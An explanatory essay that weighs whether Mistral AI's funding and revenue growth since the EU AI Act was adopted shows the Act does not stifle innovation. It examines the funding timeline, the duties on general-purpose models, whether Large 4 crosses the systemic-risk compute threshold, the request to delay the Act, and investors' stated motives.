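# Does Mistral's growth since the EU AI Act refute claims that the Act stifles innovation?

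## What is the argument from Mistral's growth, and what is it meant to refute?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, former researchers at Google and Meta, founded it in April 2023. It is best known for its open-weight language models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. It makes money by hosting models, licensing software and building applications for large businesses and public bodies. In May 2026 Mensch, its chief executive, gave sworn evidence to a French parliamentary inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records that Mistral had grown from about fifteen people besides the founders to 1,000 staff, made about three-quarters of its sales in Europe, and was aiming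 for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates uses of AI mainly according to their risk. According to Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024), most systems face no obligations, a few uses such as social scoring are banned, and high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk mitigation and data quality. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit. Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, and these affect Mistral most directly.

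Critics were warning that the Act would stifle innovation before its text was final. The argument from Mistral's growth is a reply to them. While the EU wrote, adopted and began to apply a law on the kind of product Mistral makes, investors put more money into the company at each round than at the one before. On this argument, a law that stifled innovation would have prevented that, so the Act does not stifle innovation.

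### The rounds and the law, date by date

Whether the dates support this depends on which funding rounds came after which stage of the law. The valuations below are post-money, so they include the money raised in each round.

| Date | Mistral's financing | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2023 | €105 million | |
| December 2023 | €385 million, at about $2 billion | Negotiators reach political agreement |
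| June 2024 | €600 million, at about €5.8 billion | |
| August 2024 | | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion, at €11.7 billion | |
| March 2026 | $830 million of debt for a data centre near Paris | |
| August 2026 | | The Commission gains powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| September 2026 | €3 billion, at more than €21 billion | |
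| December 2027 and August 2028 | | High-risk duties begin, after a postponement |

Mistral's first three funding rounds all came before the Act was in force. Vanham (2023) reported that the first raised $113 million, when the company was only weeks old and had few employees and no products in development. Mistral still had no commercial product at the second round, according to French Tech Journal's *Lessons On Industrial Startups From Grenoble* (2023). The third was the largest round of any French technology firm in 2024, according to a count by the consultancy KPMG, reported in Fortune (2025). The three rounds raised about €1.1 billion in total, but they cannot show that a company can raise money under the Act, because it did not yet apply.

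Mistral raised more afterwards, though. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led the 2025 round, as École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025) reported. Samsung Electronics led the 2026 round, which Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round that any European technology company has completed. The two rounds total €4.7 billion, roughly four-fifths of all the equity Mistral has raised.

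Between June 2024 and September 2026, Mistral's valuation rose from about €5.8 billion to more than €21 billion, at least a 3.6-fold increase. This somewhat overstates the growth, because part of the rise is new cash from investors. Excluding the new money, investors in September 2025 valued the company at €10.0 billion, 1.72 times the previous valuation. A year later they valued it at €18 billion or more, at least 1.54 times the 2025 valuation with that round's cash included. Multiplying the two ratios shows that a share bought in June 2024 was worth about 2.65 times its original price by September 2026, if all the new money bought new shares and Mistral issued no others. Those assumptions are unlikely to be exactly right.

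Other starting points besides August 2024 are also reasonable. Someone who thinks that only binding duties count should start in August 2025, which leaves one year of measured growth in Mistral's valuation, from €11.7 billion to €21 billion. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for about a month when the last round was announced. But investors can factor in a law before it applies. The main terms of the Act were public from December 2023, and Mistral's valuation roughly tripled over the following six months. On that view, counting from the entry into force is unfair to the Act's defenders, since it leaves out a period in which investors already knew broadly what was coming.

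### Who makes the argument

Few named people state the argument outright. It appears mostly in commentary on funding news, where writers contrast the old line that Europe regulates while America builds with the fact that a Paris company is now borrowing hundreds of millions for a data centre. When ASML took its 11% stake in Mistral, the EU lawmaker Stéphanie Yon-Courtin called it "a game-changer for Europe" and said that it boosted innovation and digital sovereignty, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI Prospects Improve with ASML Stake in France's Mistral*. In those remarks she praised the deal but did not use it to defend the AI Act.

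Chris Horn came closer to linking Mistral's fortunes to the law, but he was making a forecast. In July 2023, when the company was three months old, his Irish Times column *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) suggested that regulation could give it a competitive advantage. He was therefore surprised that its three founders had signed a joint letter of concern about the rules.

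The Act's better-known defenders make the broader claim that the law does not kill innovation, and they defend it on grounds other than Mistral's growth. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said in January 2024 that the Act "won't harm innovation and research but will strengthen it", citing predictability and legal certainty (ANSA, 2024). Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations among member states as Spain's AI minister, told a start-up forum in late 2024 that it was an "absolute lie" that the Act was killing innovation. She said the story came from the United States and served to make European start-ups cheaper to buy. Lucilla Sioli, head of the Commission's AI Office, told the same forum that rules create trust, which leads companies to adopt AI (only 8% of EU companies used it in 2023). Science|Business reported both speeches.

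Two other defences of the Act fit poorly with the argument from Mistral. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argue that ordinary bureaucracy holds European start-ups back. They write that founding a company takes ten minutes and about €200 in Estonia, while in Belgium it costs over €1,000 in notary fees and can take weeks. The Act's safety requirements for the most capable models, they say, concern about ten rich companies worldwide and have little to do with European start-ups. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and Tamkivi is a venture investor. If they are right, a European start-up's success is weak evidence that those requirements are harmless, because the start-up may never have had to meet them.

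The other is by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, he complains that people look at two or three very successful companies in unregulated markets and conclude that having no rules is the best approach. His objection to generalizing from a few successes is fair, and it applies equally to someone who looks at one very successful company in a regulated market and concludes that the rules do no damage.

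### The prediction that Mistral seems to test

Mistral is more than a convenient example because opponents of the rules had named it in advance. Negotiators agreed on the Act on 9 December 2023, and Mistral confirmed its €385 million round within days. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought up both in Toulouse on 11 December. He celebrated the funding as French genius, then warned that on foundation models (the term then current for general-purpose models) Europe would "regulate much more than the others", in French Tech Journal's translation. He asked for regular reviews of the law, so that the EU could revisit it "if we lose leaders or pioneers because of that". Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) reports that he also pointed out that British developers would escape the restrictions, and worried that the EU could end up regulating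 things it no longer produces or invents.

Mistral was the pioneer Macron had just praised, and Europe had not lost it by September 2026. But his warning was conditional and partly about relative position. If a French company grew several times over but fell further behind American and Chinese ones, there would still be some case that he was right.

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was leading Mistral's lobbying on the Act, had been blunter that October. He said that, depending on its final shape, the law "could kill Mistral, it could allow Mistral to grow", with much in between, though his role gave him good reason to make the stakes sound high. VentureBeat, which quoted him, judged after the December agreement that the lobbying had apparently worked, because the text gave broad exemptions to open-source models unless they posed a systemic risk. Corporate Europe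 Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes the same effort as an attempt to dilute the rules. It also quotes what Mensch told *Le Monde*: "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us".

Mistral grew under a softer law than the one O feared, so the warnings about the stricter draft were never tested. Its growth does count against anyone who kept predicting ruin once the final text was known, but Mensch was not among them. In *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports him saying that the Act was not Europe's biggest problem and naming market fragmentation as a major one.

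Mistral develops foundation models, so it is about as exposed to the rules on those models as a European company can be, which makes its success stronger evidence that the Act doesn't stifle innovation. But it can also pay for lawyers far more easily than almost any other European AI start-up, which weakens that evidence.

### Three claims behind one phrase

"The Act stifles innovation" can mean at least three things:

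- (a) No major AI company can grow in the EU under the Act.
- (b) The Act leaves the EU with less AI innovation than it would otherwise have.
- (c) The Act will do harm once its main duties apply.

Of these, a single success can contradict only (a), because one counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens. According to VentureBeat, Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, expressed the underlying fear when he said that the best regulation would be worth little if there were no European companies. For Mistral to be the counterexample, it must be a major company and must have grown under legal duties that actually applied to it. At €21 billion, it seems to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the law has required of it so far. But careful critics do not claim (a). Macron said "if" and O said "could", so disproving (a) leaves most of the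 criticism unanswered.

Claim (b) compares the EU as it is with the EU as it would have been without the Act. Mistral's funding rounds show only how the company did with the Act in place. To use invented figures, if investors would have valued Mistral at €30 billion in September 2026 without the Act, then the Act did damage and Mistral grew anyway, but if they would have valued it at €15 billion, the Act helped. The funding history is the same in both cases, so people can read it in opposite ways. In an article from the business school ESCP, Meissner mentions Mistral's billions and says that Europe's progress is happening "despite the regulation and not because of it". The rounds alone support that reading no better than they support the reading of the Act's defenders.

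Claim (b) is also about every other company in the EU, including those that nobody founded. Mensch's own evidence to the Assemblée nationale describes how Mistral could prosper while the sector as a whole loses. He said that Mistral employs five compliance staff to deal with data protection, copyright and the AI Act together. For a company of its size this is bearable, if tedious. A person thinking of starting a company would be frightened by it, he said, and would want to leave for the United States; in technology, regulation favours the big. If he is right, rules with a fixed cost could even protect Mistral from newcomers, and its growth would then be partly a symptom of the harm that (b) alleges. (The same goes for the advantage that Horn predicted: a gain for Mistral need not be a gain for European AI.)

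Mensch has a stake in the debate, and he did not say how many founders have left. Clark Parsons, who runs the European Startup Network, agreed in 2024 that AI companies were leaving London and Paris for San Francisco "almost weekly", but he pointed to capital, early customers, talent and easier stock-market listings rather than regulation itself. By contrast, Mario Draghi, in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, called the Act's ambitions "commendable" but warned that its overlaps with data protection law could shut European companies out of early AI innovations, as Science|Business noted. Settling whether the Act stifles innovation would require comparing many companies and estimating how they would have fared without it.

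Claim (c) is about the effects of the high-risk duties, which do not start until December 2027, so a funding round in 2026 cannot disprove it. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, raised a similar worry in December 2024. He noted that implementation of the Act was only in its early phases, and saw reasons to be concerned about a really negative impact on certain parts of the AI sector. Mistral's valuation does give a little information about the future, since investors pay for later profits and could read the text of the law. If they had expected the remaining duties to ruin Mistral, they would presumably have paid less. But this is only evidence about Mistral's prospects as its backers see them, and it is very little evidence about the smaller firms that build hiring or credit tools, which the high-risk duties mainly affect.

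## Which of the Act's costs has Mistral faced so far?

Critics of the Act respond that Mistral did most of its growing before most of the Act's costs began. They argue that a law costs a company little while legislators are still writing it. The expense comes later, when staff have to produce documents, regulators can demand them, and customers have to meet rules of their own.

Mistral has largely yet to face the costs of the Act's high-risk duties, but it has faced some from the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied to it since August 2025.

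### The duties on Mistral's models

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four tasks:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.
- Tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of publishers and artists to opt out of data mining.
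- Publish a summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template.

Open models are exempt from the first two tasks unless they pose a systemic risk. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the copyright duty has no such exemption. The training summary has none either. Mistral released its Large 3 and Ministral 3 models under the permissive Apache licence in December 2025, so they probably qualify for the exemption.

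Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4, probably doesn't qualify as free and open-source. Anyone can download and modify it, but Maier (2026) notes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that a company offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that kind of condition disqualifies a licence as free and open-source.

Mistral has also signed the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, as have OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers, while the safety chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. The copyright chapter requires signatories to respect machine-readable opt-outs, avoid websites flagged for infringement, and give copyright holders a contact point for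 complaints, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Publishing a training summary is the only duty that outsiders can check. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but that the AI Office could not enforce it for another year and providers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. Many companies used this leeway. In December 2025, a week after Mistral released its 3-series, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that no meaningful summary existed for those models or for the latest ones from OpenAI and Google. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries, none from a major provider.

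Mistral has since filled in the form for several models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 is five pages long. (It is dated July 2025 but lists the model's release as December, so Mistral presumably finished it later.) Mistral names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the form's section for the most relevant domains crawled, Mistral describes types of website but names no domains.

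The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, grades this summary and those for Large 3 and Small 4 C for both transparency and usefulness. It lists two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, as missing a summary they should have. Pleias, a much smaller French company, gets A+ on both counts, so the paperwork itself can't be very expensive.

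The larger potential cost is having to disclose training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI developers are, quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". A full summary of the data would give rivals and copyright holders information that Mistral prefers to keep private, and so far it has disclosed little. That could change, since the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the disclosure requirement. The Commission can fine providers that break the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral reaches the €1 billion in revenue it is aiming for this year, its maximum fine would be €30 million.

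There is no official estimate of what these duties cost a company like Mistral. The closest available evidence is Mensch's statement that five employees handle data protection, copyright and the AI Act together. Assuming each costs €150,000 a year with overheads, which is probably too high, the total is €750,000, or less than 0.1% of the revenue target. This excludes engineers' time and outside lawyers, but includes work that Mistral would have to do even without the AI Act. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, its effect on a valuation of €21 billion would be hard to detect.

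### Whether Large 4 crosses the systemic-risk threshold

Mistral's compliance costs could be higher if one of its models is classed as a systemic risk. Mistral would then have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can contest this.

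The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads. For each one, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program corrects it. Only the active parameters count because Large 4 is a mixture of experts: it has about 1.05 trillion parameters, but it routes each token through a small fraction of them. Maier gives 49 billion active parameters, or 52 billion with the embedding and output layers. Using the higher figure:

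6 × (52 × 10^9) × tokens = 10^25, so tokens ≈ 32 × 10^12

Large 4 would therefore cross the threshold if it was trained on about 32 trillion tokens, or 34 trillion on the lower count. That is an ordinary amount for a large model. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. Mistral does not appear to have published a figure for Large 4. A training summary would not show whether the model crossed the threshold either, because the top bracket on the template is "more than 10 trillion" tokens.

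The hardware gives a second estimate of the training compute. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 3,800 of them running at full speed for 60 days could do about 4.9 × 10^25. Mistral would have reached the threshold by using about 20% of that capacity, which is at the low end of the 20% to 40% that large training runs commonly achieve.

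Large 4 is therefore probably at or over the threshold, though this is far from certain. "Roughly two months" is vague, and some of that time may have gone on reinforcement learning, which tends to use chips less efficiently. However, the Act counts cumulative computation, so the total also includes the three more weeks of reinforcement learning Mistral did before releasing the weights in late October.

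The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In its guidance on AI agents, it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Mistral advertises Large 4 for agentic work and ranks it among the world's top five models for cybersecurity, so a designation would not be very surprising.

Mistral might do some of the extra work even without the Act. Before releasing Large 4's weights, it had cybersecurity companies and state authorities attack the model to find weaknesses. But Large 4 came out in October 2026, a month after the latest funding round, so no investor had yet seen Mistral handle the systemic-risk duties for this model when that round took place.

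### How the rules for models became lighter

Mistral would have had heavier duties under an earlier draft of the Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have required every provider of a foundation model, open or not, to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, control the quality of its data, and register the model in an EU database.

France led the resistance among governments, with Cédric O making Mistral's case. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish a standard description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that risk comes from how people apply a model, so the law should regulate applications. Mensch made the same argument publicly. This approach suited Mistral, which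 sold models, because regulating applications would have moved most of the burden to those who built products with them.

The Act has cost Mistral little so far partly because negotiators in 2023 accepted much of what its side wanted. The final text does include binding duties and fines, which the joint paper had opposed. But most of Parliament's requirements on risk now apply only to models above the systemic-risk threshold, which perhaps two models in the world exceeded when negotiators agreed on it.

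### The high-risk duties fall mainly on Mistral's customers

None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Once they do, a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on a Mistral model will be the provider of a high-risk system. It will have to manage risks, check its data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and demonstrate conformity before using the tool. An employer that buys a tool for sorting job applications will have fewer duties, as a user. Mistral will owe these companies information about the model it supplies. It also builds applications for clients, and could become a high-risk provider itself if it puts its own name on one.

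Most estimates of the Act's cost are about this part of it. The Commission's own, from 2021, rest on a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS led. They assume an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop:

| Cost | Commission's estimate (2021) |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verification, per system | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Human oversight, per user and year | €5,000 to €8,000 |

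The two costs per system total 5% to 9% of development costs. In the study's separate estimate for a quality-management system, a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, drew much more alarming estimates from the same study. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the total at €31 billion over five years, and the cost to a business with €10 million in turnover and one high-risk system at up to €400,000. The second figure is about the top-of-range cost of a new quality-management system plus a year's maintenance. CEPS researchers objected that the think tank had taken their highest figures, which were for companies that did none of the required work already, and applied them to AI investment in general,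 when the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk.

CEPS seems right about the total. The figure for a single small company is harder to dismiss, because a start-up selling its first hiring tool may well have no quality-management system. All these numbers are forecasts based on a 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Nobody can check them against experience until the duties begin.

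### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models were due to start, the heads of more than forty European companies published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". The signatories included Mistral, Airbus and ASML (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*), as well as BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Philips. The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the letter. General Catalyst, an American venture-capital firm that had already invested in Mistral, had set up the initiative.

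The signatories complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules, which they argued endangered the growth of European AI champions and the ability of older industries to adopt AI. They wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems, and the Commission to use the time to simplify the rules. They had a fair point about timing, because the code of practice was two months late and companies would soon have to meet duties without the document meant to explain how.

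The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters. The Commission published the code on 10 July, and Mistral signed it within weeks. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August.

The Commission agreed to the other half of the request in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, mainly on the ground that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It moved the duties for listed areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

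The Omnibus also extends some of the Act's concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps". The Council of the EU says this is so that growing companies don't suddenly face the rules for large ones. The category has a limit of 750 employees, so Mistral, with about 1,000, is too large to qualify.

The letter counts against citing Mistral as proof that the Act is harmless, because Mistral thought the duties troublesome enough to ask for a delay. It is weaker evidence that the duties do serious damage, because signing an open letter takes little effort and a company can want relief from a burden it could easily bear. Mistral didn't get the delay for its own models, and two months later it closed a funding round at twice its previous valuation.

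### What Draghi blamed

Critics of EU technology rules often cite Draghi's September 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, which criticises regulation at length. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He gave the AI Act's computing threshold as an example of a precautionary rule and noted that some leading models already exceeded it.

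But Draghi's report gave regulation as one cause among several. Draghi also blamed a fragmented single market, expensive energy (European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones) and a shortage of risk capital. The EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. Of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over $1 billion, close to 30% had moved their headquarters abroad. Most of these problems are older than the AI Act, so Europe's lag in AI is not by itself evidence against the law.

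In a speech on 16 September 2025, a week after Mistral announced its €1.7 billion funding round, Draghi called the Act a source of uncertainty. He said that its first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the code of practice had helped to clarify responsibilities, but he wanted the high-risk stage "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". This is the most careful version of the critics' argument about timing. It fits Mistral's record well, because the company has grown under the rules that Draghi thought had gone smoothly, while the high-risk rules have yet to take effect.

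### What investors could foresee

Mistral's valuation is still relevant evidence even though some of the Act's duties had not yet started, because investors could take future duties into account. In September 2025 the high-risk duties were due to start in eleven months, and the Commission had just refused to pause them. Investors nevertheless valued the company at €10 billion, not counting the new money they were putting in.

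They also had reason to account for any burden on Mistral's customers, because Mistral would sell less if the high-risk duties led banks and employers to buy less AI.

A valuation combines the size of an expected harm with the chance that it happens. If investors in September 2025 thought there was an even chance that the remaining duties would arrive in full and on time, and that this would cut Mistral's value by 20%, they would have taken 10% off the price. A company worth €11.1 billion without the threat would then have been valued at €10 billion, and outside observers could not have detected the discount.

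Investors had reason to expect a delay. ASML had asked for a postponement two months before it led the round, and by the time of the 2026 round the postponement was law. Investors may also have expected the burden to fall less on Mistral than on small companies that build high-risk tools, which make up only part of Mistral's market, or on the would-be founders Mensch thinks the rules deter.

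## Why did investors back Mistral?

Investors may have considered the Act's costs when they valued Mistral, but they publicly gave other reasons for investing. ASML, which led the 2025 round, gave the most detailed explanation.

### The ASML deal

ASML invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder, with a stake of about 11%. ASML (2025) announced that its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, would join Mistral's Strategic Committee, where he can advise on strategy and technology. The two companies agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations.

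In *ASML CEO*, an interview with the Dutch financial newspaper FD, ASML's chief executive Christophe Fouquet said each of the company's chip-making machines generates about a terabyte of data a day. ASML's existing software limited what it could do with this data and how quickly it could adjust a machine. But ASML never lets its own data or its customers' data leave the company, so it needed a partner willing to adapt its models to those conditions. Fouquet said this was Mistral's whole business model. He also expected all AI models to become similar in the long run, which would make it less important to have the most capable one.

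Fouquet said that European "sovereignty has never been the goal," though he would be happy if the deal contributed to it.

Some analysts didn't believe him. The investment bank Jefferies pointed out that thousands of large companies use AI in product development without buying a stake in their supplier, and concluded that ASML's motives were mainly geopolitical. Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform, called the deal "a bet on the future of a sovereign tech ecosystem", according to The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe’s best AI hope*.

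Jefferies is right that ASML could have used the models without owning part of Mistral. But ASML could have wanted the shares as an investment, since it would profit if the collaboration made Mistral more valuable. Fouquet's denial is weak evidence by itself, because ASML sells to Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States and has good reason to avoid seeming to take sides. His account of the data problem is more convincing because it is specific and fits what Mistral sells.

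The AI Act plays no part in either explanation. ASML didn't mention it in the announcement, and only two months earlier had signed the letter asking for a clock-stop. Coverage of the deal that mentioned regulation treated it as an obstacle. Reuters' *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* lists tougher regional rules among the remaining roadblocks for European technology.

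### Public and American money in the 2026 round

Samsung Electronics led the €3 billion round in September 2026, with PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, which has roughly €5 billion. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

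Two other public investors took part. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg invested for the first time, and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, added to its earlier investment. Mistral AI did not disclose how much of the €3 billion each investor contributed, so the public share is unknown.

The Commission enforces the Act against Mistral and also set up a fund that buys Mistral's shares. This complicates the argument from Mistral's growth, because if the Act made private investors more reluctant, public money could make up the difference and the funding total would not show the harm.

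That probably isn't the main reason, because many private investors joined the same round. They included two new investors, BlackRock and the private-equity firm Advent, and several American shareholders that invested again: Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, Nvidia and Salesforce's venture arm. Americans have backed Mistral since its first round in 2023, when investors included Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google (Fortune, 2026).

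American funds have little reason to pay for European independence as a political goal, so they presumably expected a profit. Their investment is therefore better evidence than the Commission's investment that the Act hasn't made Mistral unattractive. The evidence still isn't very strong, because investors could not escape the Act by choosing OpenAI or Google instead. It covers every company that offers models in the EU. Mistral is just more exposed to it, since it makes about three-quarters of its sales in Europe.

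Samsung's motives are harder to judge. Mistral presented the backing of ASML and Samsung as a sign of confidence in AI that industrial companies can control, but it included no statement from Samsung. Samsung makes memory chips, which AI data centres need in large quantities, so it may have wanted a customer as well as a return, though this is a guess.

### Revenue and the AI boom

Mistral's sales grew very quickly between its last two funding rounds. *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, daily.dev's summary of a Forbes profile, gives the full-year figure for 2025. TIME (2026) reports that annualised sales in early 2026, which project the current rate over a whole year, were roughly twenty times the level of a year earlier. *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the April target.

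| Period | Mistral's revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $200 million | Full year |
| Early 2026 | $400 million a year | Annualised |
| End of 2026 | $80 million a month, or $960 million a year | Target, April 2026 |
| End of 2026 | €1 billion | Target, May 2026 |

Mistral also had more than 125 large corporate customers by September 2026, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, up from more than 100 in the spring. A few customers, including ASML and the French bank BNP Paribas, are also shareholders, so some of the revenue comes from companies with an interest in Mistral's success.

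The ASML round valued Mistral at about $14 billion, or 70 times its 2025 revenue. The Samsung round valued it at about $24 billion, or 60 times its annualised revenue from early 2026 and 25 times the April target. These comparisons are rough, because 2025 revenue includes months after the ASML deal and sales had probably risen further by September 2026. But investors don't seem to have paid more per dollar of sales in 2026 than in 2025, so higher sales are enough to explain the higher valuation.

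Paying 60 or 70 times revenue only makes sense if investors expect years of rapid growth, so Mistral's sales don't explain the price. Investors were betting on such growth across the whole AI industry. Around the time Mistral raised €1.7 billion, OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single round and Anthropic had just raised $13 billion.

Investors are putting more money into AI almost everywhere, which makes it even harder to tell from Mistral's funding rounds how the company would have done without the Act.

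### Customers looking for an alternative to American suppliers

The best-documented reason for Mistral's sales is that some customers, especially in Europe, don't want to depend on American companies. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement can force American technology companies to hand over data, even data stored abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that European calls for "sovereign AI" had grown stronger as the Trump administration took a combative approach to European technology rules.

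President Emmanuel Macron personally encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its two strongest models for 18 days because of the US government's security concerns. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes European banks, hospitals and public bodies suddenly losing the best tools they had. The suspension gave customers and investors a concrete example of the risk Mistral had been warning about. The Samsung round followed less than three months later, but the suspension can't explain Mistral's earlier growth.

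Mistral's open-weight models also address this worry, because the developer can't switch off a model that runs on the customer's own servers. Fouquet said ASML needed something close to this.

But a customer doesn't need a European supplier to keep control of its data. According to 虎嗅网, one unnamed customer recently replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones (Qwen, GLM and Kimi) running on European servers, and halved its costs. A single customer's switch is weak evidence about the wider market.

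Mistral's founders describe its appeal differently. Briefly's *A leading European AI startup says its edge over Silicon Valley* reports Mensch as saying that the company's edge over American rivals in Europe isn't dramatically smarter models, and attributes that edge to Mistral's not being American. Fortune (2026) reported that his co-founder Timothée Lacroix told an American conference in June 2026 that "It's not really about not being American" and that the goal was to be a global company. Lacroix was speaking to potential American customers, and in September 2025 only about half of Mistral's €1.4 billion in contracts came from within the EU. Distrust of American suppliers probably explains much of Mistral's European business and less of its business elsewhere.

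### Whether EU rules helped Mistral

Some defenders of regulation say the Act did no harm and also expect EU rules to favour suppliers like Mistral that find it easier to comply. That expectation has some merit, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act.

The AI Act itself gives European companies no preference, and OpenAI and Google can spread the cost of its duties over far more revenue. Its exemptions for open models help Mistral, but they also help Chinese developers of open models, and Mistral Large 4 probably doesn't qualify. Mistral could gain a real advantage once the high-risk duties begin, because banks and employers might then prefer a model they can inspect and run themselves, but this hasn't happened yet.

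Data-protection law is more likely than the AI Act to have attracted investors to Mistral. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts how companies send personal data outside the EU. European customers can therefore face a legal problem with an American supplier subject to the Cloud Act that they wouldn't face with Mistral. Deutscher notes that customers can run Vibe, Mistral's AI agent, on their own premises, which makes compliance easier in some industries. The AI Act has no general rule about where a company must keep its data, so this benefit would exist without it.

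Rules on cloud sovereignty, which favour suppliers under European control, could help Mistral even more. In its 2026 policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral asks for several of them:

- Public buyers in strategic sectors would prefer companies under European control.
- EU institutions would use European AI unless no viable alternative existed.
- Developers training models in the EU above a certain amount of computation would have to use infrastructure from companies established there.

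The EU doesn't have the rules Mistral is asking for, so they can't explain its growth so far. Investors might still have paid something for the chance that the EU would adopt them.

No investor or customer appears to have publicly named the AI Act as a reason for choosing Mistral. This is only weak evidence that the Act played no part, because companies rarely discuss regulation when they announce a deal. Still, anyone who claims that the Act helped Mistral needs positive evidence, and the available evidence points instead to data protection and an American surveillance power.

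### What Mistral says is holding Europe back

Mensch's complaints about the AI Act have been fairly mild since it became law. In March 2025, he said the Act wasn't Europe's biggest problem. He called it premature and too focused on the technology, but "in a workable state". Bertuzzi reports that he also worried about whether European companies were ambitious enough in adopting AI.

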